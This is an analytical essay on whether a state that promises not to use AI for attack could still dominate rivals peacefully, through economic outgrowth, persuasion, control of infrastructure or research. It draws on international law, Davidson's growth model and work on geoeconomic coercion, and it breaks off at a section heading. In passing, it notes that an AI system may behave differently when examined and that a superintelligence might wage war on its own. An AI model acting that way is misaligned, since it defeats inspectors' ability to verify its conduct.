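# Non-military routes to decisive strategic advantage under a ban on AI attack

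## What a promise not to attack forbids and what it leaves open

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the work humans can do. Companies in the United States and China are openly trying to build it. A state that got there well ahead of its rivals might gain a great deal of power over them, and the rivals know this. One proposal for reducing the danger is a no-attack commitment, a state's promise, ideally one its rivals can check, that it will not use its AI systems to attack them. No such pact exists. Even a state that fully kept the promise could still grow far richer than its rivals, sway their citizens, control the things they depend on, or leave them behind in research. Nobody has settled whether any of these could let it dominate them without military force.

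### Why the promise would be narrow

A government that expects a rival to acquire overwhelming AI may be tempted to strike before that happens. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that this danger exists even if an overwhelming advantage is technically impossible, because a frightened government acts on what it believes. The country leading in AI therefore has its own reasons to reassure the others.

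The broadest reassurance would be that the leader's AI systems have harmless aims, but nobody outside could check this. A modern AI system is a very large array of numbers adjusted by training. Its developers did not write its aims in code and cannot determine them with much confidence after training, and a rival government sees less than the developers do.

A ban on one kind of conduct would give inspectors a narrower question to answer. They would need to know only whether a system will take part in an attack, not everything it is disposed to do. They could run it through simulated crises to see whether it plans a strike, and read the rules on which the developer trained it. Once the system was in use, a breach would often leave wreckage, or at least a victim with reason to complain. This evidence would fall well short of proof, since a system may behave differently under examination, and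 a state could show inspectors one system and deploy another.

Patell and Guest give two reasons why promises about future power are hard to believe. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that restrains a state today, such as a damaged reputation, may look trivial once the state holds an advantage worth far more. The second, the type shift problem, is that leaders are replaced or change their minds, so sincere intentions now are weak evidence of intentions later. They propose a remedy called restraint, in which the United States would commit not to threaten the survival of other states. One measure they consider is writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that govern AI models. A no-attack commitment is narrower than restraint because it rules out one method of threatening a state's survival, whereas restraint rules out the threat by any means. The narrower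 promise is appealing because methods are easier to observe than outcomes, but it leaves other methods open.

### What would count as decisive

The feared outcome is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2014 for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". Patell and Guest use a more demanding definition, in which a state can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and hold that position indefinitely. Bostrom's definition requires only that the holder could achieve domination, not that its position would last.

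Neither definition mentions weapons, though most writers on the subject have had weapons in mind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reviews statements by experts and describes one cluster of opinion as the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI systems take over AI research, a small lead becomes impossible to close, and the leader uses its AI to develop new weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's retaliatory forces, drone swarms, and defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. The sequence ends with a disabling strike or the threat of one. A no-attack commitment, if kept, would block only that last step. The leader could still build a missile shield, since doing so attacks nobody, and automate key industries, which the paper also lists and which requires no weapons.

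Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) puts the peaceful possibility directly: a country that outgrew all others might reach a decisive strategic advantage without aggression and without breaking any international norm. To judge such a claim one needs a standard, since plenty of peaceful leads are merely large. A permitted route, meaning a way of gaining power over rivals that a no-attack commitment does not forbid, is decisive on its own if it meets three conditions:

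1. The rival cannot restore the balance by lawful means, for example by finding other suppliers, joining a trading bloc, copying the leader's technology or speeding up its own research.
2. The leader gets its way on the rival's vital interests, such as who governs it, what territory it holds and whether it keeps its own armed forces.
3. The leader neither uses force nor threatens it.

The Arab oil embargo of 1973 meets the third condition but fails the first two. Brosche (1974), in *The Arab Oil Embargo and United States Pressure against Chile*, recounts that during the Arab-Israeli war that October, the Arab exporters agreed to cut production by at least five per cent a month and stopped all shipments to the United States and the Netherlands. They wanted Israel to leave the land it had occupied in 1967 and the legal rights of the Palestinians to be restored. Brosche judged that the embargo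 had largely achieved its goals. The exporters did gain diplomatically, and they spared most members of the European Community a further cut in appreciation of the Community's political stand. But the embargo was not decisive. It directly affected about six per cent of American oil consumption. The United States also had ways to respond, including a proposal by the law professor Richard Gardner to refuse American exports to countries that withheld raw materials. Most of the exporters lifted the embargo in March 1974, while Israel still held most of the land.

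The third condition is harder to apply than it looks. A country with most of the world's output could afford most of the world's weapons, and a rival might give way out of fear of them even if no one threatened it. The economic lead would then not have been decisive on its own, because the rival yielded partly to military power.

### Where the law separates force from pressure

States have already made a general promise not to attack each other. Article 2(4) of the 1945 United Nations Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's aims. The Charter does not define "force", but delegates at the San Francisco conference that drafted it rejected Brazil's proposal to extend the article to economic measures.

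In 1964 a special committee of the United Nations tried to agree on what the article meant. The United Kingdom wanted "force" to mean armed force, and cited the San Francisco records as evidence that the word excluded economic and political pressure. Ghana, India and Yugoslavia jointly proposed that "force" should include any pressure that had the effect of threatening a state's territorial integrity or political independence. The committee could not agree on a definition. Under the joint proposal, strong enough economic pressure would have counted as force because of its effect on the victim, even if the means were peaceful. One delegate also asked whether an increase in military potential could itself be a "threat" of force, but took no position.

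Twenty-two years later the International Court of Justice (1986) had to decide which of a series of real acts counted as force. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, Nicaragua complained that the United States had armed and financed the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, had mined Nicaragua's harbours and had cut off its trade. A reservation to the Court's jurisdiction prevented the judges from applying the Charter as a treaty, so they decided the case under customary law, which consists of general practices that states accept as legally binding. Both governments agreed that the customary rule on force was essentially the same as the Charter's.

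The judgment yields a scale of gravity. Armed attack is the most serious level. It covers action by regular forces across a border, and also the sending of armed bands if the operation's "scale and effects" match those of an attack by regular forces. Lesser uses of force come next, and the Court put the arming and training of the contras here. Funding the contras was, by itself, less serious still. It was an unlawful intervention in Nicaragua's affairs but not a use of force. The Court held that an intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion over matters that a state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy.

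Nicaragua argued that the end of American economic aid, a 90 per cent cut in its sugar quota and the general trade embargo of May 1985 together amounted to systematic intervention. The Court replied briefly that it was "unable to regard such action on the economic plane" as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. It was aware of the contrary view, since earlier in the judgment it had quoted a 1972 resolution in which the Organization of American States reaffirmed a duty not to coerce other states by economic measures.

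The embargo was still unlawful, for a different reason. The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, a summary of the judgment, records that the judges found by twelve votes to three that the embargo breached a treaty of friendship and commerce the two countries had signed in 1956. General law did not prohibit the economic pressure, but a specific written promise did. States that want to limit such pressure therefore have to agree to the limit in writing.

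It is unclear how far the ruling reaches. The Court addressed only the measures before it, taken by one trading partner, and gave no reasons that would settle whether a supplier may cut off something the victim cannot get elsewhere. Cutting off access to a chokepoint, meaning a supply or service that one party controls and others cannot quickly replace, might look more like coercion to a future court than the loss of a sugar quota did.

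The judgment also permits a state to use force in self-defence only if it has suffered an armed attack, though the Court left open whether a state may respond to an imminent one. On this reading, a government may not lawfully go to war merely because it is losing a peaceful race.

### Eight acts on either side of the line

A no-attack commitment for AI could draw the line between forbidden and permitted acts where the Charter does, or somewhere else. If its drafters started from the Charter, they would classify common forms of rivalry roughly as follows.

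| Act | Standing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile strike | Forbidden | The plainest case of armed force |
| Destructive hacking | Forbidden | Code that bursts a dam has the effects of a bomb |
| Planting hidden access in a power grid | Disputed | Nothing breaks, but the access could serve a later attack |
| Espionage | Disputed | No general treaty bans it, though particular methods can violate sovereignty |
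| Covert influence | Disputed | Unlawful if it coerces; persuasion may not |
| Export cut-off | Permitted | The International Court of Justice found no breach of customary law, but a trade treaty may forbid it |
| Buying a port | Permitted | The host state allows the sale and keeps its sovereignty |
| Out-inventing a rival | Permitted | No rule limits how fast a state may innovate |

The entries on hacking and power grids are inferences from the 1986 judgment, which dealt with rebels and harbours and used the phrase "scale and effects" about armed bands. Applying that phrase to hacking is reasonable when the hack destroys something physical. The inference gets weaker as the damage becomes less tangible, so an operation that erased a country's bank records would be harder to classify than one that flooded a valley.

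Hidden access to a power grid would be the hardest problem for the drafters of a pact. The same access can be used to spy on the grid or to shut it down, and a victim that discovers it cannot tell which was intended. If the pact did not explicitly cover such access, each side could install it, call it espionage and formally keep its promise while able to break it with a single command.

The 1986 Nicaragua judgment offers a little evidence on espionage. The International Court of Justice attributed high-altitude reconnaissance flights to the United States, and it listed overflights as violations of Nicaragua's sovereignty but not as uses of force. Spying from inside another state's airspace was thus unlawful without being an attack. The status of covert influence depends on what counts as "coercion". Paying for an armed rebellion coerces a government, but a flood of convincing messages from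 a concealed foreign source leaves every voter formally free to disagree. The judgment offers little guidance on whether such messages are coercive.

### A proposed peace treaty that covers superintelligence

*Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Carayannis and Draper, 2022) proposes a treaty that would bind states not to fight with advanced AI. It responds to the danger that a state might use an artificial superintelligence, an AI well beyond human ability, to wage war for global domination, or that the superintelligence might wage such a war on its own. States would undertake not to declare or engage in war with one another, especially nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber war, the last of which includes AI-enhanced war. Complaints of breaches would go to the United Nations. The treaty would take effect once 40 member states had ratified it, and an optional protocol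 would commit governments to negotiate an end to their internal armed conflicts.

A separate Cyberweapons and Artificial Intelligence Convention, modeled on the Biological Weapons Convention, goes further than a no-attack commitment by banning possession. Its parties would promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or retain cyberweapons or "AGI or artificial superintelligence weapons". A ban on possession would be much harder to check than a ban on use, because inspectors would have to decide when a general-purpose system that can design both bridges and missiles becomes a weapon.

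Carayannis and Draper expect states to join for mixed motives. They cite the political scientist Giovanni Mantilla, who found that Britain and the United States ratified the 1949 Geneva Conventions both out of self-interest and to look civilised to others. The precedent gives them only limited support, because the Conventions regulate how states treat the wounded, prisoners and civilians, and do not require states to give up a weapon that might win outright. Carayannis and Draper concede that the treaty may not stop a determined state, and put their hope in the condemnation and resistance that a violator would meet. They also hope that a superintelligence would take the treaty as evidence of what humanity wants, which is much more speculative.

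Early in their article, they cite the worry that the first state with AGI could "lock in" economic or military supremacy. The treaty terms they then describe address only military supremacy. A state that joined, disarmed its AI and never attacked anyone could still pursue economic supremacy at full speed.

### The four permitted routes

The first route that a promise not to attack leaves open is economic growth. Some economists and AI researchers think AGI could bring superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself rises over time. Forethought argues that if larger economies then grow faster than smaller ones, an early lead widens until one country produces nearly everything. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that feedback widens until the follower can no longer catch up.

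Persuasion targets a rival's decisions rather than its resources. AI systems can argue with millions of people at once and adapt to each of them, and Patell and Guest include expertly designed influence operations among the things powerful AI might make possible. If the rival's voters or officials came to want what the leading state wants, the rival would no longer see a need to restore the balance of power.

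Control of infrastructure and supplies depends on chokepoints. The leader might own the ports and data centres that a rival relies on, or be the only seller of the AI services that run the rival's hospitals and banks. The leader does not have to cut anything off as long as the rival knows that it could.

Research is the fourth route, and the other three partly depend on it. If AI systems speed up the research that improves AI, each advance helps produce the next, a process called an intelligence explosion. Adherents of the dominance doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe expect any gap between leader and follower to keep growing once this begins. Technology diffusion, the spread of inventions by trade, copying, hiring, publication or theft, tends to narrow the gap. For example, a follower does not have to repeat the leader's discoveries if it can buy the product and take it apart.

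## The view that a leader could peacefully outgrow the rest of the world

Economic growth is the permitted route with the most detailed argument behind it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, made that argument in a 2025 essay that he called speculative. He tentatively concluded that the country leading in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, provided it made a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading.

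### Why growth might speed up

In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same constant percentage rate, the ratio between their outputs stays the same. If American output is eight times British output today and both grow this way, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson expects AGI to change this, because it would let a country turn output into labour. At present a country can spend its income on machines and buildings, but it has no comparable way to produce workers. Once AI systems and robots can do people's work, a country can build more labour as it builds machines. More output then pays for more labour, which produces more output, and the growth rate rises.

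Growth may have accelerated in a similar way before. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argued that for most of the past 10,000 years extra output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. World growth took thousands of years to climb from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, and then only about five centuries to reach 3 per cent. This feedback loop broke around 1880, when people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, and growth there settled at roughly 2 per cent a year per person. AI workers would restore the loop. The figures for early centuries are uncertain, and Davidson concluded only that growth above 30 per cent a year by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain".

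### What the equation implies

To show how a lead would widen, Davidson uses a simple equation for superexponential growth:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is an economy's initial output, t is the time since then, and k is a constant that is the same for every economy. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. The denominator shrinks towards zero, and output becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kY₀). No real economy could do that, but the date is a convenient benchmark.

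Suppose world output starts at 100, with one bloc producing 60 and the other 40, and the blocs neither trade nor copy each other. The equation then gives the following results.

| Time elapsed, as a share of the time to the leader's blow-up | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99% | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

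Most of the divergence comes late. If the leader starts out growing at 3 per cent a year, the blow-up is about 33 years away. The leader's share reaches 86 per cent in year 30 and 98 per cent in year 33. The follower loses relative advantage but never gets poorer, and its output has almost tripled by then.

The result does not depend on output ever becoming infinite. Davidson also explains it by measuring the lead in years. At today's growth rate of 3 per cent, an economy 50 per cent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, the gap stays at 14 years, but each year brings more growth. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large as its rival. The argument therefore needs output to double every couple of years. Davidson thinks it plausible that at the limits of technology both AI labour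 and physical infrastructure could double in weeks.

### Trade and the need for half of world output

The equation assumes that countries don't trade with each other. They do, and Davidson accepts that this makes the trading bloc, rather than the country, the relevant unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else carried on, the others would outgrow it. Under the same equation, its share of world output would fall below 5 per cent by the time the rest of the world was 90 per cent of the way to its own blow-up, the point at which the equation makes output infinite.

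A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Past that point, it can refuse to trade and still increase its lead, or trade only on terms that preserve it. Davidson doubts that a country below half could bargain for terms that would raise it above half, since its share would shrink if talks failed. He adds that a century of trade has not given the United States a majority of world output.

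He thinks an AI lead might let a country outgrow the rest of the world, and compares it with the industrial revolution. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. American output is now a third of the rest of the world's. If it grew eightfold relative to the rest, the American share of world output would be about 70 per cent. China's output is a quarter of the rest of the world's, and the same growth would bring its share to two-thirds.

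The comparison with Britain is weak support for a share as high as 70 per cent. Britain's rise took four centuries, more than half of them before industrialisation, and it conquered an empire in that time. A country going from 1 to 8 per cent can also draw on a world many times its size for customers and materials, while one going from 25 to 70 per cent has to become most of the world economy itself. Britain's history shows that a technological lead can multiply a country's share, but it is not an example of a country passing half.

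A bloc would not have to wait for such a rise. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia together already produce 50.5 per cent of world output, but the loss of any one member would take the bloc below half.

### Whether the leader could go it alone

No country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and if America cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more of them. Davidson grants that a sudden break might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, but argues that a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. If output then doubled every year or faster, the leader would soon recover the loss, and it might accept a few weeks or months of slower growth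 in exchange for dominance. The leader could also separate gradually, so that its output never fell, or use its ability to manage alone as leverage to negotiate a deal that spared everyone the loss.

This reply assumes that the break hurts both sides equally. Suppose the leader has 70 per cent of world output and loses two-thirds of it, because its growth relies on imported chip-making machines, while the rest of the world loses only a sixth of its output. The leader would then hold 48 per cent of what remains, and by Davidson's reasoning the rest of the world would outgrow it. So a leader's total output matters less than whether it can replace the specific goods its AI industry imports.

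### Copying

Davidson finds one objection fairly convincing, which is that followers can copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for much of the late twentieth century partly by copying. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek has already built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that performance rose with the computing power used for each answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Followers can also train their own models on the outputs of a model they pay to use.

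He expects copying to be widespread by default, mainly because of commercial incentives rather than espionage. AGI would give American companies an enormous supply of cognitive labor, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States. The companies would earn most by combining the two. In one of his examples, American AI systems teach German workers to build advanced robots in existing German factories, and those robots then build the next generation in Germany. A single American AI company might keep most of the profit, but if several competed, much of it might go to the German firms.

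A government determined to outgrow the world would have to forbid many of these sales. Each sale enriches the seller and raises American output, but it also shrinks the American share of future world output. Companies have no reason to consider that loss, because it falls on the country as a whole. Davidson also expects many Americans to object to impoverishing friendly democracies for the sake of dominance.

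He describes two ways the effort might happen anyway. A small group might seize power in the United States, with obedient AI systems running the government and much of the economy, and block the trades. Or the United States and its allies might extend their existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. He thinks the second is more likely. A bloc led by China could do the same if China took the lead. A no-attack commitment would not prevent either bloc from doing this, because refusing to sell to a rival is not an attack.

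Davidson is least certain about the part of his argument that concerns diffusion. He does not know how fast technology would spread after AGI, how difficult it would be to block that spread, or how hard a leader would try to.

### The danger of setting a precedent

If 100 people each controlled one per cent of output, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But 26 of those 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

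Davidson gives several reasons why they might join regardless. Plotters have often staged coups despite the risk that someone would later overthrow them. Members might also use AI to make binding promises never to split. He puts more weight on two other replies. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and within a single country the government could stop any faction from breaking away.

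The second of these does not help an alliance, because no government rules over its members. The United States already produces almost half of the combined output of itself and its allies. If AI raised that share any further, the United States would pass half and could outgrow its allies just as the bloc had outgrown the rest of the world. The allies would have to rely on American goodwill, although the United States would need their output to reach half of the world total in the first place.

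### Energy from space

Besides outgrowing its rivals, a country could pull ahead by taking resources that nobody yet owns. Forethought mentions the high seas and patents, but the largest such resource is sunlight, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If energy were the only limit on production, a country that captured the rest could multiply output about a billionfold.

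Space resources matter most to the argument because they could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the United States reached 90 per cent of world output through better technology. Eventually it would approach the limits of what technology can do, its growth would stop, and other countries would catch up. But if it had meanwhile claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's energy, other countries could match its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy.

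It is less clear whether space could also create dominance, and Davidson leaves the question open. A country with 60 per cent of output might be able to claim only 60 per cent of the new resources, especially if other countries saw what was at stake and hurried to claim their share. But arriving first might give it a large enough advantage to claim more than 90 per cent.

Under a no-attack commitment, the leader's position would be weaker than he suggests. It could launch more solar collectors than anyone else, but it could not shoot down a rival's, so to keep others out it would have to occupy the best places first. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also bars states from appropriating outer space, so claiming most of the solar system would be hard to reconcile with the idea that a country could outgrow the world without breaking any international norm.

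### A single company

Davidson also asks whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI. It might gain one by automating its own research before its competitors did, then buying up most of the world's AI chips or lobbying for favourable regulation. It would then control nearly all of the world's high-quality thinking, but it would still need factories, machines and robots to act on it.

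Davidson estimates that the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, or four times a world output of $100 trillion. Even a company spending $1 trillion a year could not surpass that through purchases alone, so it would have to own capital that reproduces itself. Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of such capital and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If the capital doubled every month, it would grow to $512 trillion (2⁹), more than the rest of the world has.

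The scenario depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Davidson estimated that physical capital would at first take about a year to double after AGI. At that pace, $1 trillion would become only about $1.7 trillion in nine months, and the company would need its monopoly to last more than eight and a half years. He later added that the right starting point was the end of the rapid software progress that might follow AGI, rather than AGI's arrival, because AI would by then be much more capable and might design machines that multiply faster. This made the scenario more plausible to him, though he still thought it unlikely.

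A company could avoid sales that help its rivals more easily than a country could, because a single management team controls all of its sales. But the company would also have to keep its own government from intervening, and the government would have strong reasons to intervene, because industrial capacity on that scale could easily be converted to making weapons.

### Why most economists expect no explosion

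Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public to forecast American economic growth. The median forecast in every group was 2.5 per cent a year, slightly above official projections.

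The economists also forecast growth for a scenario in which AI had surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was only 3.5 per cent, with an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent. They gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey. The survey closed in February 2026, and AI has advanced quickly since, so the 14 per cent may be out of date. That objection applies less to the growth forecast, which already assumes rapid progress. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

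Some of the economists pointed to shortages of energy and chips, or to the decades that electricity took to raise productivity. The objection with the most developed theory concerns bottlenecks. Most production needs many tasks, and doing some of them perfectly does not make up for doing others slowly. Economists call the slow tasks weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

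Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on the idea. Suppose that machines become infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. As a stand-in for all cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti take s to be one-third. With their preferred σ of 0.3, infinite productivity in a third of the economy raises output by less than a fifth. If machines took over 95 per cent of the economy in the same way, output would rise about 3.6 times. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5 per cent.

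These results depend heavily on σ. At 0.5, infinitely productive cognitive work raises output by half, and at 0.75 output more than triples. At 1 or above there is no bottleneck. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5 and note that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. It is therefore reasonable to expect a bottleneck, but its strength is uncertain.

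Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and output becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones (2026) likewise argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only once the vast majority of weak links are gone.

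So Jones and Tonetti disagree with Davidson less than the forecasts suggest. His AGI does physical as well as mental work, which removes the human bottlenecks by definition, and Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth when that happens. They differ on how long the last tasks will remain unautomated. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy that fully automates software research and just 5 per cent of the research in other sectors, and its output becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if the automation of further tasks advances fast enough, which Jones and Tonetti doubt.

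Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year. Korinek and colleagues are more cautious. In their most extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 per cent a year by 2030, with AI doing almost half of today's cognitive work. They don't assign this scenario a probability, and they leave out rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation.

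Davidson's 14-year head start shows how much these differences matter. The table below gives the leader's share of its and its rival's combined output, assuming both economies follow the same growth path 14 years apart and the rival cannot shorten the gap by copying.

| Growth rate during the 14 years | Leader's share |
|---|---|
| 3% a year, roughly today's rate | 60% |
| 3.5% a year, the economists' median for 2050 under rapid AI progress | 62% |
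| 15% a year, the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues | 88% |
| Doubling every two years, the pace Davidson's argument needs | 99% |

A 14-year lead hardly widens at the growth rate economists expect. If growth is 15 per cent a year, the lead becomes very large, though the follower still produces about an eighth of the combined output and might keep a substantial army.

### What Davidson leaves out

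Davidson deliberately set aside whether other countries would use force to stop a leader from pulling ahead. This omission is serious because, in the 60–40 example, the follower still has a third of world output halfway to the blow-up. If it understood the trend, it would know that its chances in a war were getting worse every year.

He also set aside whether the leader could turn its wealth into military dominance. Forethought's later podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* covers this question. Its summary suggests that a leader with twice a rival's output could have a 30-year lead in technology, enough to dominate the rival militarily. But if growth worked by making others fear the leader's weapons, it would not be decisive on its own.

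It is unclear why the rival would obey a leader that does not use force. The follower in the example ends up with 2 per cent of world output, but it is almost three times as rich as when it started and still has its own government, territory and army. The leader would need some peaceful way to turn its wealth into control over what that government does.

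## The view that control comes through dependence and persuasion

A leader does not need to be far larger than its rivals to control them if they depend on what it sells or come to share its goals. On this view, the spread of technology may help the leader, even though it weakens the case for outgrowing the world. In Forethought's example of German factories run by American AI, Germany could grow as fast as the United States, but its factories would be in trouble if the supplier withdrew the AI. Forethought also asks, without answering, whether American companies could instruct their systems not to help foreign firms copy new technology, or could gradually buy most of the world's physical capital.

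### How trade becomes influence

The economist Albert Hirschman worked out the basic theory in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), using Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe as a leading example. Other economists rarely cited the book at first, according to *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, but it is now a founding text of geoeconomics, the study of how states use economic ties for political ends.

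Hirschman distinguished two ways in which trade makes a state powerful. It brings in goods that strengthen the state, including goods it would need in a war. It also gives the state influence, because any government can stop its country's foreign trade, and everyone who gains from that trade fears losing it. The influence depends on how unequal the loss would be. Suppose a small country sells 60 per cent of its exports to a large neighbour, and those goods make up 1 per cent of the neighbour's imports. If the trade stopped, the small country would need new buyers for most of its exports, while the neighbour would lose little. A state that wants influence therefore has reason to buy things its partners cannot easily sell elsewhere, and even to overpay for them.

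Trade also creates influence by giving people inside the dependent country a reason to want good relations. Farmers and manufacturers whose income depends on a large neighbour's orders will press their own government to stay on good terms with it. The neighbour does not have to threaten anyone, and these producers may sincerely believe that friendship is in the national interest. Hospitals and banks that had built their work around a foreign AI system would have the same reason to oppose a quarrel with its supplier.

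Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, explain why a dominant state may prefer to press foreign companies directly. A company considers its own loss from a concession, which may be much smaller than the concession's value to the dominant state. A bank loses little by dropping one client at that state's request, but if every bank does so, the client is ruined. Pressing the companies' own government instead gives up some of this advantage, but they note that the government may be able to influence domestic firms that the dominant state has little direct power over.

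### Watching a network and cutting others off

Hirschman was mainly concerned with trade between pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, study networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. One hub is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. Banks use it because other banks do, so a better service could still fail, since a great many banks would have to switch at once. Companies build such hubs to save money, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it against other states.

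Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can exploit a network hub. The panopticon effect is collecting information that passes through the hub, and the chokepoint effect is shutting others out or penalising them for using it. The two require different laws and institutions. The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could compel American technology companies to hand over foreigners' data, but it had no institutions for making those companies cut off other countries.

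A state whose companies sold AI to foreign governments might gain power over them through both dependence and persuasion. A finance ministry that used a foreign system to prepare for trade talks would reveal to the supplier which terms the ministry would accept. Under a no-attack commitment, the supplier could still end the service, and might also be allowed to read the ministry's questions.

Unlike a bank choosing a messaging system, a ministry can use an AI model that no other ministry uses, so it could switch supplier without waiting for others to move. If several countries sold comparable systems, none of them would control a hub. Farrell and Newman make a similar point about oil, which has too many sellers to offer a single point of control.

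### Why the last few per cent matter most

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) defines a dominant state's power over a buyer as the gap between what the buyer earns with access to the state's goods and what it would earn without them. This gap limits what the state can get, because the buyer will refuse any demand that costs it more.

The gap widens sharply as a supplier approaches monopoly. Suppose a country buys an input from several foreign suppliers, and one that accounts for a share s of its spending withdraws. For the same money, the country can now buy only this fraction of the usable input it had before:

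(1 − s)^(1/(σ − 1))

Clayton and colleagues express the same relation as a rise in price. Here σ measures how easily one supplier's version of the input can replace another's. Jones and Tonetti used the symbol for substitution between different tasks, which is much harder. When σ is high, the buyer hardly cares whose version it uses. As σ falls towards 1, the versions become harder to substitute, until losing even a small supplier halts production.

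The table shows how much usable input the buyer loses. Clayton and colleagues use a σ of 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services. The middle column is only illustrative.

| Share of the supplier that withdraws | Loss if σ = 6 | Loss if σ = 4 | Loss if σ = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 21% | 59% |
| 90% | 37% | 54% | 95% |
| 99% | 60% | 78% | 99.7% |

When σ is 4, a supplier gains more power to do damage by going from 90 to 99 per cent of the market than it gained from its first 50 per cent. Clayton and colleagues therefore argue that an alternative provider with a tenth of the market is enough for a small or medium-sized economy to withstand much of the coercion, and that this provider would not gain comparable power.

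Nobody knows what σ would be for advanced AI. It would be high if a hospital could swap one model for another over a weekend, and low if the hospital had spent years fitting its procedures to one model. It would also be lower in the first week after a cut-off than a year later. If only the leader's models could do a certain kind of work, the leader would have a near-monopoly on that work, however many companies sold weaker systems.

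The formula covers a single input, but the harm to a whole economy also depends on how much that input matters and whether domestic firms can supply it. Clayton and colleagues use trade data for 2019 to estimate the total harm. They consider a coalition of the United States, the euro area, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Taiwan and others, which supplies over 80 or 90 per cent of the financial services that many countries import. If the coalition withheld all its exports, even the most exposed country they chart would lose no more than about a third of its firms' profits. Profits are roughly a fifth of income in the model, so national income would fall by less than a tenth. China, which makes much of what it needs at home, is the least exposed country on the chart.

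A government would be unlikely to give up its army or its independence to avoid a loss of that size. But the estimates assume that firms have time to rearrange their purchases, and they leave out wider effects such as a financial panic. They also describe economies that did not yet run on AI. If foreign systems did most of a country's work, losing them would be much worse than losing its imports would have been in 2019.

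### Governments that run on a rival's AI

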